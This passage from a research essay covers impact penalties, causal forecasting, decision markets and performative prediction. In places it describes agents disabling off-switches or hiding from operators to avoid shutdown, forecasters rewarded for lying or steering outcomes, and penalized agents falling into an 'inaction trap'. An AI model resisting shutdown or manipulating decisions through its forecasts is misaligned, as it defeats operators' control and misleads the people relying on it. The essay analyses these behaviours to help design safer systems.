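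The 2020 work also formally defined interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, any behaviour earns more than the baseline behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every run. When they counted only tasks that would have been achievable by default, it never took it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the same change reduced the average number of interferences per run from 0.64 to 0.05.

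### Attainable utility preservation

The penalty that Turner and colleagues proposed, attainable utility preservation, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Each i is an extra goal with its own reward, Q_i is the highest discounted reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal after an action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The other main difference is the absolute value, which makes this penalty count the gains that relative reachability ignores. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. If an agent would be switched off by default, hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But this penalty also discourages improvements people would welcome.

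They tested it on five grid worlds, including one in which the agent could disable its off-switch, and the full method passed all five. Changing the baseline or counting only losses made it fail at least one. Leaving out the forward prediction did too, because disabling the switch makes little difference one step later. The extra goals didn't have to resemble what the designers cared about, and five chosen at random were enough on the box test.

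### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing, and almost any driving looks harmless compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road, where inaction always ends in a crash, an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe course of action, but that nobody has a general way to find one for tasks that need continuous control.

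Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't blamed for outcomes it didn't cause. Both positions are reasonable, but they require different forecasts. A planner for the motorway would need a forecast of the default to show which changes are due to the plan, and a forecast of a safe alternative to show whether the plan is more dangerous than it needs to be.

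Chaotic systems such as the weather pose a further problem, because any action changes the details of their future and so looks like a large change. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent will then either do nothing or, if the designers weaken the penalty, do real harm with too little penalty. They point to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular futures.

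This helps with the weather but can hide harm elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who knocks over a vase on 10% of visits to a room. Suppose an agent prevents all ten breakages in 100 visits but breaks the vase itself on ten of the other 90. The probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so comparing probabilities shows no effect. Survival rates hide Treatment 2's extra deaths in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues would compare the two futures with the same chance events in each, but they see no clear way to do that outside a simulation.

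Recent work applies these penalties to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's formula to agents that write code and play text games. It uses scores from several overseers, and its baseline is a cautious default action. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a simpler penalty on agents that do favours for other teams, some of which harm a team that isn't present. The penalty reduced the rate of harm in the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less.

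In *RLVP* (2026), agents that were penalized for bad actions but not rewarded for finishing the task never succeeded in any training run. Doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, and the paper calls this result the "inaction trap".

### The next-best plan

A planner that advises people differs from an agent in direct control, because people usually do something else if they reject its advice. The dam's operators would go back to their own rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar baseline, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 for an agent that can hand any decision to a human. This baseline is the expected performance if the agent handed over every decision.

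Environmental law in the United States requires a comparison of this kind. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must publish a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. The original Act required only "alternatives to the proposed action", but Congress rewrote the clause in 2023. The March 2026 text, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires a reasonable range of alternatives and, for a no-action alternative, an analysis of "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". An agency that proposes to clean up a leaking mine, for example, must describe what the leak would do if the mine were left alone. President Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December 2026, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).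 Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* reports that the law narrows the scope and type of these reviews, so the March wording may no longer be current.

Federal guidance reproduced in *What does the "no action" alternative include?* gave "no action" two meanings. If an agency is revising a management plan already in force, no action means continuing with that plan. If it is deciding on a new project, no action means that the project doesn't go ahead. The guidance also treated predictable actions by others as a consequence of the agency's choice not to act. By that reasoning, if a town would pile up sandbags after rejecting a levee, its no-plan forecast should include the sandbags.

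## How can the effects of a plan be forecast and tested?

Once people have chosen a baseline, the planner still needs evidence about what its plan would do. Often the only evidence is a record of what happened when people adopted similar plans and when they didn't. Such records can mislead, because people's reasons for adopting a plan often affect the outcome too.

Take the levee again, in a town where nobody reads the planner's answer. Expected losses were 12 million without a levee and 9 million with one. Suppose these are averages over wet and dry years, which are equally likely:

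| | No levee | Levee |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 20 | 14 |
| Dry year | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 12 | 9 |

Suppose also that the levee is a temporary barrier that a council can put up for a single year, and that a weather service reliably warns councils before each wet year. Councils build in 90% of the years with a warning and in 10% of the others. In a record of 200 years, half of them wet, 90 wet years and 10 dry years would have a levee, and the average loss in those years would be (90 × 14 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 13 million. The 100 years without a levee would include 10 wet years and 90 dry years, with an average loss of (10 × 20 + 90 × 4) / 100 = 5.6 million.

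A planner that learned from this record, without the warnings, would forecast losses of 13 million a year if the council builds levees and 5.6 million if it doesn't, so it would advise every town against them. A town that followed the advice would lose 12 million a year instead of the forecast 5.6 million.

Neither 13 nor 5.6 is a mistake in arithmetic. Both are right for an insurer who learns whether a town has built, but the council needs to know what building would do, and its own decision won't change the weather. With W for the weather, L for losses and B = 1 for building, the two calculations are

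E[L | B = 1] = Σ P(W | B = 1) · E[L | B = 1, W] = 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13,

E[L | do(B = 1)] = Σ P(W) · E[L | B = 1, W] = 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.

They differ only in the weights. Learning that a council has built raises the probability of a wet year to 90%, but setting B from outside leaves it at 50%.

The planner can do the second calculation only if the record includes each year's weather. It can then compare wet years with wet years and dry years with dry years, and it will find that the levee saves 6 million in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. A council that has just received a warning needs the 6 million figure rather than the average of 3 million. Without the weather, a longer record would only give the same 13 and 5.6 more precisely. The planner must also adjust for the right facts. If it compared only years in which the same amount of water reached the houses, it would wrongly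 conclude that levees do nothing, because levees work by keeping water away from houses.

### The pneumonia model

A medical project in the mid-1990s came close to acting on a forecast of this kind. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

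Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The doctors on the project also suggested that people with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and so reach a doctor earlier, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk.

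A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made their risk look low. Caruana and colleagues state that these patients have a much higher risk than average if they stay out of hospital. The program had estimated the chance that a patient with asthma would die when given the usual treatment, but the admission decision depended on the chance that the patient would die if sent home.

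The usual check on a predictive program would not have caught this error. Researchers hold back some patients from training and test how well the program predicts which of them died. But those patients had also received the usual treatment, so a program that rated asthma as protective would have scored better than one that didn't. The most accurate programs in the project were neural networks. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

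The researchers kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial anyway. They knew how to fix the asthma error, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't read the networks to find other errors. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It made the same error about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it by hand.

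Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model again linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed removing or redrawing such terms in the model after further investigation. A redrawn term rests on medical knowledge, because the records contain few untreated asthma patients.

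### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A program that makes choices can make a similar error about its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) examined sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series. Language models are the best-known example. A sequence model trained on records of an expert can predict what the expert will do next and what will happen afterwards. Developers may then let it act in the expert's place by having it carry out the actions it predicts.

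In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The training records come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The model has no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice like any other in the records, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. It would have predicted the same for box 2 if it had picked that one, but the true probability is one half for each box.

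Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything else as ordinary evidence. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true, drops out. The model then updates on the contents of the box but not on the fact that it was opened.

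This error can persist after bad results. Ortega and colleagues also describe a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it plays machine 3 and treats its own choice as evidence, its estimate that machine 3 is best rises to 60% before the result is known. If the machine then pays nothing, the estimate falls only to 33%, which is still higher than the initial 20%. If the model instead treats the choice as an intervention, the same loss lowers the estimate from 20% to about 8%.

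The simulation had three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model took its choices as evidence, two of the three runs settled mostly on a wrong machine, and one of them played machine 3 in nineteen rounds. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one. Six runs are too few to measure the difference between the methods reliably, but the calculation above explains it.

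A planner trained on the councils' records could produce a falsely reassuring forecast in the same way. Suppose it hasn't seen this year's weather warning and proposes not to build. If it treats its own proposal as though a well-informed council had made it, it will infer a 90% chance of a dry year and forecast losses of 5.6 million. The right forecast is 12 million, because a proposal made without the warning is not evidence about the weather.

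Ortega and colleagues suggest training a model to avoid the error by having the expert present. The model predicts the expert's next action, then acts on its own guess. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point, and training penalizes the model for giving that action a low probability. The model gets no reward or penalty for the action it actually took. For observations, the penalty depends on what actually happened. With enough of this training, the model learns to treat its own past actions as interventions.

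But many planners will have only old records to learn from, and Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. When the model chooses differently from the expert in a record, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record may begin with the model's action, but the hidden fact may have been different in that case. More records don't remove the difficulty, though it matters less when the model's observations reveal most of the hidden fact, as they would for a planner that receives the weather warning.

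### Forecasts that nobody can score

Even a planner that reasons correctly about interventions needs to test its forecasts, but it can compare only one of them with what happens. If the council builds the levee, it finds out whether the with-plan forecast was accurate, but not what that year would have been like without the levee. A planner that compares twenty plans can check at most one of its twenty forecasts this way.

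This also affects a forecaster's incentives. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use decision markets to choose between actions. A prediction market pays traders for improving a public forecast. A decision market contains one prediction market for each possible action, in which traders forecast what will happen if the organisation takes that action. The organisation reads the forecasts and chooses an action. It settles the market for that action once the outcome is known and cancels the others.

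*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. The company pays the expert the new forecast's quadratic score minus the old one's. The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule that gives a forecast p a score of 2p(ω) − Σp² when outcome ω occurs.

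If the expert is honest, wind looks better and the company chooses it. The expert has improved only the solar forecast, and the company cancels the solar market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The false claim costs the expert nothing because the company cancels the wind market, and the expert can expect the company to pay 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

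The expert in this example doesn't care about energy or the company, so the incentive to steer the decision comes entirely from the scoring. Othman and Sandholm identified the problem in 2010, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states their result as an impossibility. If a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that it is the one they would really prefer. Asking an AI for forecasts conditional on each action stops its answer from changing the outcome through the choice of action, but the AI can still influence which action people take.

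Outsiders with a stake in the decision can exploit the same gap. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that trades in a cancelled market have no financial effect, so an expert can distort that market's forecasts without losing money. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who suspected manipulation trusted market prices less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the prices.

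### Giving every plan a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) found a way to restore honest reporting. The decision maker gives every action some chance of selection and divides each score by the probability of the action it chose. If d is the probability of an action and s is the ordinary score for the forecast for that action, the action contributes d × (s / d) = s to the expert's expected payment. The probability cancels, so the expert gains nothing by changing that probability.

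Suppose the company chooses the better-looking investment 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The expert's expected earnings are then:

| | Honest report | Claims wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Company always picks the better-looking option | 0 | 0.22 |
| 90/10 lottery, ordinary scores | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 90/10 lottery, scores divided by probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

With the lottery and ordinary scores, the expert still gains from the false claim about wind, because it is tested only one time in ten. If the company also divides the score by that probability, the one test counts ten times as much. The false claim then loses the expert 0.32 on average, which is more than the 0.22 the expert earns for correcting solar.

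Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery has to include every action. If an action has no chance of selection and two experts disagree only about that action, any given report has the same expected payment for both. No scoring rule can then make each expert do strictly better by telling the truth.

In this example, the lottery lowers the company's chance of a profit only slightly, from 40% to about 39.3% by the honest expert's figures. But it makes the payments erratic. If the lottery picks solar, which has a 10% chance, an honest expert wins or loses about 6.7 points, compared with 0.67 under ordinary scores. If solar's chance were one in a thousand, the expert would win or lose about 667 points. The company might owe more as the lottery gets closer to always choosing the best option, and Chen and colleagues show that there is no upper limit. They suggest setting the chances to fit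 the budget. If the company can pay at most 20 points and the worst payment before weighting is 0.67, it must give solar at least one chance in thirty and can give wind the rest.

An AI in training isn't paid wages, so developers can give it a large score without going bankrupt. But the rarity of the tests is still a problem. If the chance of a test is one in a thousand, the developers would have to make about a thousand such decisions before the solar forecast was scored once.

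A decision maker also might not follow through on a commitment to risk taking a worse action. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who must risk hiring the slower of two software developers to get honest forecasts about both. They concede that this is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers, and they add in the later article that the decision maker may end up taking the least preferred action. However, the decision maker doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities in advance. The experts only need to believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the scores will reflect that chance.

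### Do market prices measure effects?

In 2025 there was a debate about whether conditional markets measure causal effects at all, even when every trader is honest. Suppose traders bet on flood losses in two markets, one that counts only if the council builds the levee and one that counts only if it doesn't. They trade before the weather warning comes out, and the council decides afterwards. Traders in the first market get their money back unless the council builds, so only the years in which it builds matter to them. Honest traders would set a price of 13 in the first market and 5.6 in the second. These prices are good forecasts of what will happen in each case, but the council would be wrong to treat the difference between them as the effect of the levee.

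The prices would be right if the traders knew everything that the council's choice depended on. If everyone expected the council to ignore the warning and follow the market, its choice would reveal nothing about the weather, and honest traders would set prices of 12 and 9. Publishing the warning before trading starts would also help. The prices would then show a saving of 6 million in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Officials often know things that they can't publish, and a better-informed trader may move the prices just before the market closes and so change the decision. Early traders would have to allow for that, and their prices would again reflect what the decision reveals.

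A lottery solves this problem as well as the incentive problem. If the council built by the toss of a coin, levees would be as common in dry years as in wet ones, and the average losses with and without one would be 9 and 12. Even an uneven lottery will do if somebody records the odds. Suppose the councils' 90% and 10% were the odds of real lotteries, held after the warning. Dividing the loss in each year with a levee by the chance of building that year gives

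(90 × 14 / 0.9 + 10 × 4 / 0.1) / 200 = 9.

The same calculation for the years without a levee gives 12. Chen and colleagues use these weights to make experts report honestly, and here they recover the levee's effect even though levees were more common in wet years. But the weights work only if the decision to build was made at random, with known probabilities. If the councils that built in dry years did so because their river banks were weak, the answer would be wrong again.

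### Paying for a recommendation

People who can't accept a lottery could ask an expert for one recommendation and a forecast of its results, rather than forecasts for every plan, and then always follow the recommendation. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments would make the expert name the best plan and forecast honestly.

Rewarding an expert for accurate forecasts doesn't work, because it favours plans whose results are easy to predict. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, and another plan is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast scores 0.25 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one, so the expert will recommend the bad plan and correctly forecast its failure.

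The solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the result. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected profit m for the recommended plan and receives m × y − m²/2, where y is the actual profit. The expert in effect buys m shares for a total price of m²/2. If the true expected profit is μ, the best report is m = μ, which earns the expert μ²/2 on average. If wind would make 3 million and solar 2 million, an honest expert earns 4.5 for recommending wind and 2 for recommending solar. Claiming that wind would make 4 million reduces the payment from 4.5 to 4. The expert therefore does best by recommending the better plan and reporting its value truthfully, and the company never has to take the worse one.

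The drawback of this arrangement is that the company learns only one number. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome, such as how variable the profit is or how likely a particular event is. Any reward for getting those details right would bias the recommendation.

That is a serious limit for a planner whose users want to know about side effects. Suppose a town pays its planner in shares of the town's savings and leaves the village downstream out of the measure. The planner will do best by recommending whatever saves the town most, even if it floods the village, and will gain nothing by forecasting the village's losses correctly. Shares also give the planner a stake in events. Oesterheld and Conitzer want this because it makes the expert prefer good results, but it is safe only if the measure covers everything people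 care about. They add that when several experts advise, nobody should be able to sell shares short, because an expert who did so would profit if the project went badly.

### A random project for comparison

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest another way to judge a recommendation. They discuss oracles, AI systems that people confine to answering questions. In one of their designs, the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. For example, it might choose which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. People then fund that project and, for comparison, a second one picked at random from the list. They reward the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one.

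Suppose there are three projects, worth 10, 6 and 2. If the oracle chooses the best, a random one of the other two is worth 4 on average, so the expected reward, which is the difference, is 6. Choosing the middle project earns 0 on average and choosing the worst earns −6, so the oracle does best by picking the best project. The comparison also removes luck that affects both projects, such as a good year for the whole field. People always fund the oracle's choice, so the main decision requires no lottery, but they must also fund one extra project for the comparison.

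The method works only for plans that people can carry out side by side. A town can't both build and not build a levee on the same stretch of river. The projects also must not interfere with each other. If they compete for the same staff, the oracle's choice can look better because it took staff from the other project. The reward measures an advantage over a random project rather than over no project, so if every project on the list does harm, the oracle can still earn a high reward for choosing the least harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow success to be judged entirely subjectively, which makes the method flexible but also rewards the oracle for choosing a project that merely impresses the judges.

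The same paper warns that, for example, asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if somebody tries the treatment on the occasions that determine the oracle's reward.

### When a lottery is too dangerous or too costly

The average cost of a lottery is the chance of taking the worse plan multiplied by how much worse that plan is. If a town skipped its levee one year in ten, chosen at random, it would lose an extra 0.3 million a year on average. What it learned about the effects of levees could be worth that loss if hundreds of other towns used the result. But even a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking a plan that might cost 10,000 million would be absurd, because it would add 100 million to the expected loss.

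In medicine, the objection to randomising is often ethical. To learn how asthma affects pneumonia without intensive care, a hospital would have to send some asthma patients home at random, even though their doctors had good reason to think this would kill some of them. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says that collecting the correct data for asthma would not be ethical. Doctors can randomise when they are unsure which of two treatments is better, and a planner's users could do the same by choosing at random only among plans they would accept anyway. But that would test only the forecasts for acceptable plans, and the planner may still be wrong about more drastic ones.

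Some plans happen only once. A country deciding whether to dam its largest river can choose by lottery, but it will see only one outcome and have nothing to compare it with. Dividing by the probability still makes the expert's expected payment correct, but the country learns almost nothing from one score.

Safety checks have the same problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that predicts the harm an action would cause and blocks it if the risk is too high. People may learn from the damage that such a check wrongly passed a harmful action, but no outcome will show that it wrongly blocked a harmless one unless somebody carries out a few blocked actions at random, which would defeat the purpose of blocking them. People therefore have to examine the causal assumptions behind these forecasts directly, as the doctors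 did when they read the rule about asthma and knew how their hospitals treated such patients.

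## How can a forecast change what it predicts?

In the levee example, a planner can account for how readers will react by forecasting losses of 11 million instead of 9 million. Publishing the new figure doesn't make it wrong, because readers react to the proposal rather than to the figure. The problem is harder when people react to the figure itself, because correcting the forecast then changes the outcome again.

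Suppose 35% of a town's voters will turn out if nobody publishes a forecast. People are more willing to vote when they expect others to, so announcing a turnout of p percent leads to an actual turnout of

R(p) = 35 + 0.3p.

If a pollster announces 35%, 45.5% of people will vote. If the pollster announces 45.5% at the next election, turnout will be 48.65%, and announcing the latest result each time will bring turnout ever closer to 50%. The only announcement that comes true is 50%, since 35 + 0.3 × 50 = 50, so 50% is the fixed point. The unread-answer forecast is 35%.

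### The argument over public prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory. In 1928 he argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate the forecast. He thought the same difficulty affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

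Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, places the philosopher Karl Popper and the sociologist Robert Merton in this debate. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him and so helped bring about what they feared. Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A standard example is a rumor that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads its customers to withdraw their money until it does fail. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers may switch to it and fill it.

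In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon answered him in one about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three argued that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the announcement, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

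The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Turnout must lie between 0 and 100, so the difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 100. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 100, and if that p is announced, it comes true. In the town above, the difference falls from 35 to −35 and is zero at 50.

The proof also covers self-defeating forecasts. Suppose people in a second town stay at home when they expect others to vote, so that R(p) = 100 − p. An announcement of 50% still comes true. But the pollster can't find it by announcing the latest result each time, because announcing 35% leads to a turnout of 65%, announcing 65% leads to 35%, and the cycle repeats. The proof shows that a correct announcement exists but doesn't give a way to find it. There may also be more than one correct announcement, which Heitzig considers the usual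 case.

If the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a traffic service announces each morning whether a bridge will be jammed or clear. If it announces a jam, drivers take another route and the bridge is clear. If it announces a clear bridge, they all use it and it jams. The service is wrong every day, even if it knows exactly how drivers will react. Announcing a probability doesn't help if every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half and uses it otherwise. A probability would help if drivers reacted gradually, with a few more avoiding the bridge each time the forecast chance rose a little.

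### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this analysis from single announcements to machine learning. For example, a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and charges more interest to those with a high estimate. The extra interest makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with those settings. In the notation of interventions, D(θ) describes what follows from do(use model θ). Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction in case z. The model's average loss after its release, which Perdomo and colleagues call its performative risk, is

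PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases on which the bank scores them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own release produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back, so stability is the counterpart of a fixed point.

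Optimal and stable models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their calculation also fits an invented bank. Half of its applicants look risky and would default 60% of the time at the ordinary interest rate, while the other half look safe and would default 40% of the time. The bank sets interest rates by its forecasts. Each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the applicant's risk, and each point below 50% takes off a quarter of a point. If the bank makes matching forecasts for the two groups, such as 70% and 30%, the results are:

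| Forecast for risky-looking applicants | Share of them who default | Average squared error, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0% (right at the ordinary rate) | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70.0% (optimal) | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The forecast of 63.3% is the only one that comes true, but the bank gets a better score by exaggerating, even though squared error is a proper scoring rule. Exaggerated forecasts push both groups' default rates away from 50%, which makes defaults easier to predict. As a result, the risky-looking applicants default more often.

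Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to reduce the loss. If φ is the current model and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. The first term measures how well the new model fits the world as it is, and they call reducing it learning. The term in brackets measures how much the loss changes because the new model changes the world, and they call reducing it steering. When the bank moves from the stable forecast to the optimal one, the first term rises by 0.0044 because the new forecast fits the existing applicants less well. The second term is −0.0067, so the bank comes out ahead by steering.

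### When retraining settles down

Organizations often deal with changing data by retraining their models regularly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the world. It is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ, where the distance between two distributions is how much probability must be shifted, and how far, to turn one into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and a high γ means the loss rises quickly as the settings move away from the best ones. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so that distance shrinks towards zero when the condition holds.

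For a single number and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the first town, ε is 0.3, and the pollster's distance from 50 falls from 15 to 4.5 and then to 1.35. In the second town, ε is 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the announcements alternate forever. On the bridge, a tiny change in the forecast can turn a jam into a clear road, so no finite ε is large enough. Retraining there alternates between forecasting a 100% chance of a jam and a 0% chance. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 50%, although the bridge is always clear after that announcement.

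Perdomo and colleagues also prove, under somewhat different conditions on the loss, that every stable model is close to every optimal one if ε is small compared with γ. A bank whose interest rates hardly affect defaults has little to gain by exaggerating. But the bank usually doesn't know D(θ) for models it hasn't released, so it can't easily check how large ε is. It can check whether a model is stable by releasing it, collecting data and retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them, even when another model would do better after its own release.

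### Calibrated forecasts without continuity

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found that a forecaster can make calibrated public predictions by choosing forecasts at random, even in cases like the bridge, where public prediction seems impossible. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% probability, for example, happen 30% of the time.

Suppose the traffic service tosses a coin each morning. On heads it forecasts a 50% chance of a jam, and drivers avoid the bridge. On tails it forecasts 49.9%, and drivers take the bridge and cause a jam. The forecasts average almost 50%, and the bridge jams on half the mornings. Anyone who treats 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast will find the service calibrated.

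Perdomo's general method starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated in the long run even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One such algorithm searches for a forecast at which its past errors on similar forecasts cancel out. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, saves the rule from each round, and then picks a saved rule at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method works no matter how abruptly people react, as long as the outcome stays within known limits and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the facts the forecaster uses to make the forecast.

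Later work extends this approach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm reaches stability, whatever the reaction to its forecasts, if its average loss ends up about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable random mixtures of models that need few releases, because every release affects real people.

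But a calibrated forecast can be useless. The traffic service's forecasts are no more informative than calling a fair coin 50–50, although a driver who noticed the difference between 50% and 49.9% could predict every jam. No other forecast for the bridge would have a lower squared error, but Perdomo constructed a case in which almost any other forecast would. If the announced probability is one half or less, the event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast. If it is higher, the event becomes one point less likely than the forecast. Mixing forecasts of one half and slightly more than one half is calibrated in the same sense as before, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. A forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01, because announcing it makes the event almost impossible or almost certain.

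Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as match them. But a forecaster scored on squared error gets the same score whether it predicts with certainty that a bank will fail or that it will survive, provided the prediction comes true. The score rewards steering regardless of which outcome is better for people. A designer could add a preference for the better outcome to the loss, but the forecaster would then be choosing outcomes openly.

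### An AI that never changed its prediction

People may also respond to a prediction they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking B alone. In one experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% of those told about an AI took only box B, compared with 15.3% of those told that a random device had filled box B.

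Another experiment repeated the choice over five rounds with 201 people, who learned the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take only box B and that the other 101 would take both. The participants didn't know that these predictions were fixed regardless of what they chose. Even so, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

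The improvement came from the second group. These participants found box B empty in every round, and by the last round only 30.6% of them still took it alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of them. In the first group it remained right about half the time. Accuracy rose because people adapted to the AI, but someone who saw only the overall record might think the AI was learning about them.

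Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but there may be a simpler explanation. The prediction also determined the payment, and anyone who keeps finding box B empty has a good reason to take box A as well, whatever they think of AI. The five-round experiment had no group for whom a random device filled the box, so it can't show how much of the change depended on the word "AI". Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, so growing trust probably doesn't explain the change. They were also online volunteers playing for a few dollars, and they might behave differently when deciding about a job or a loan.

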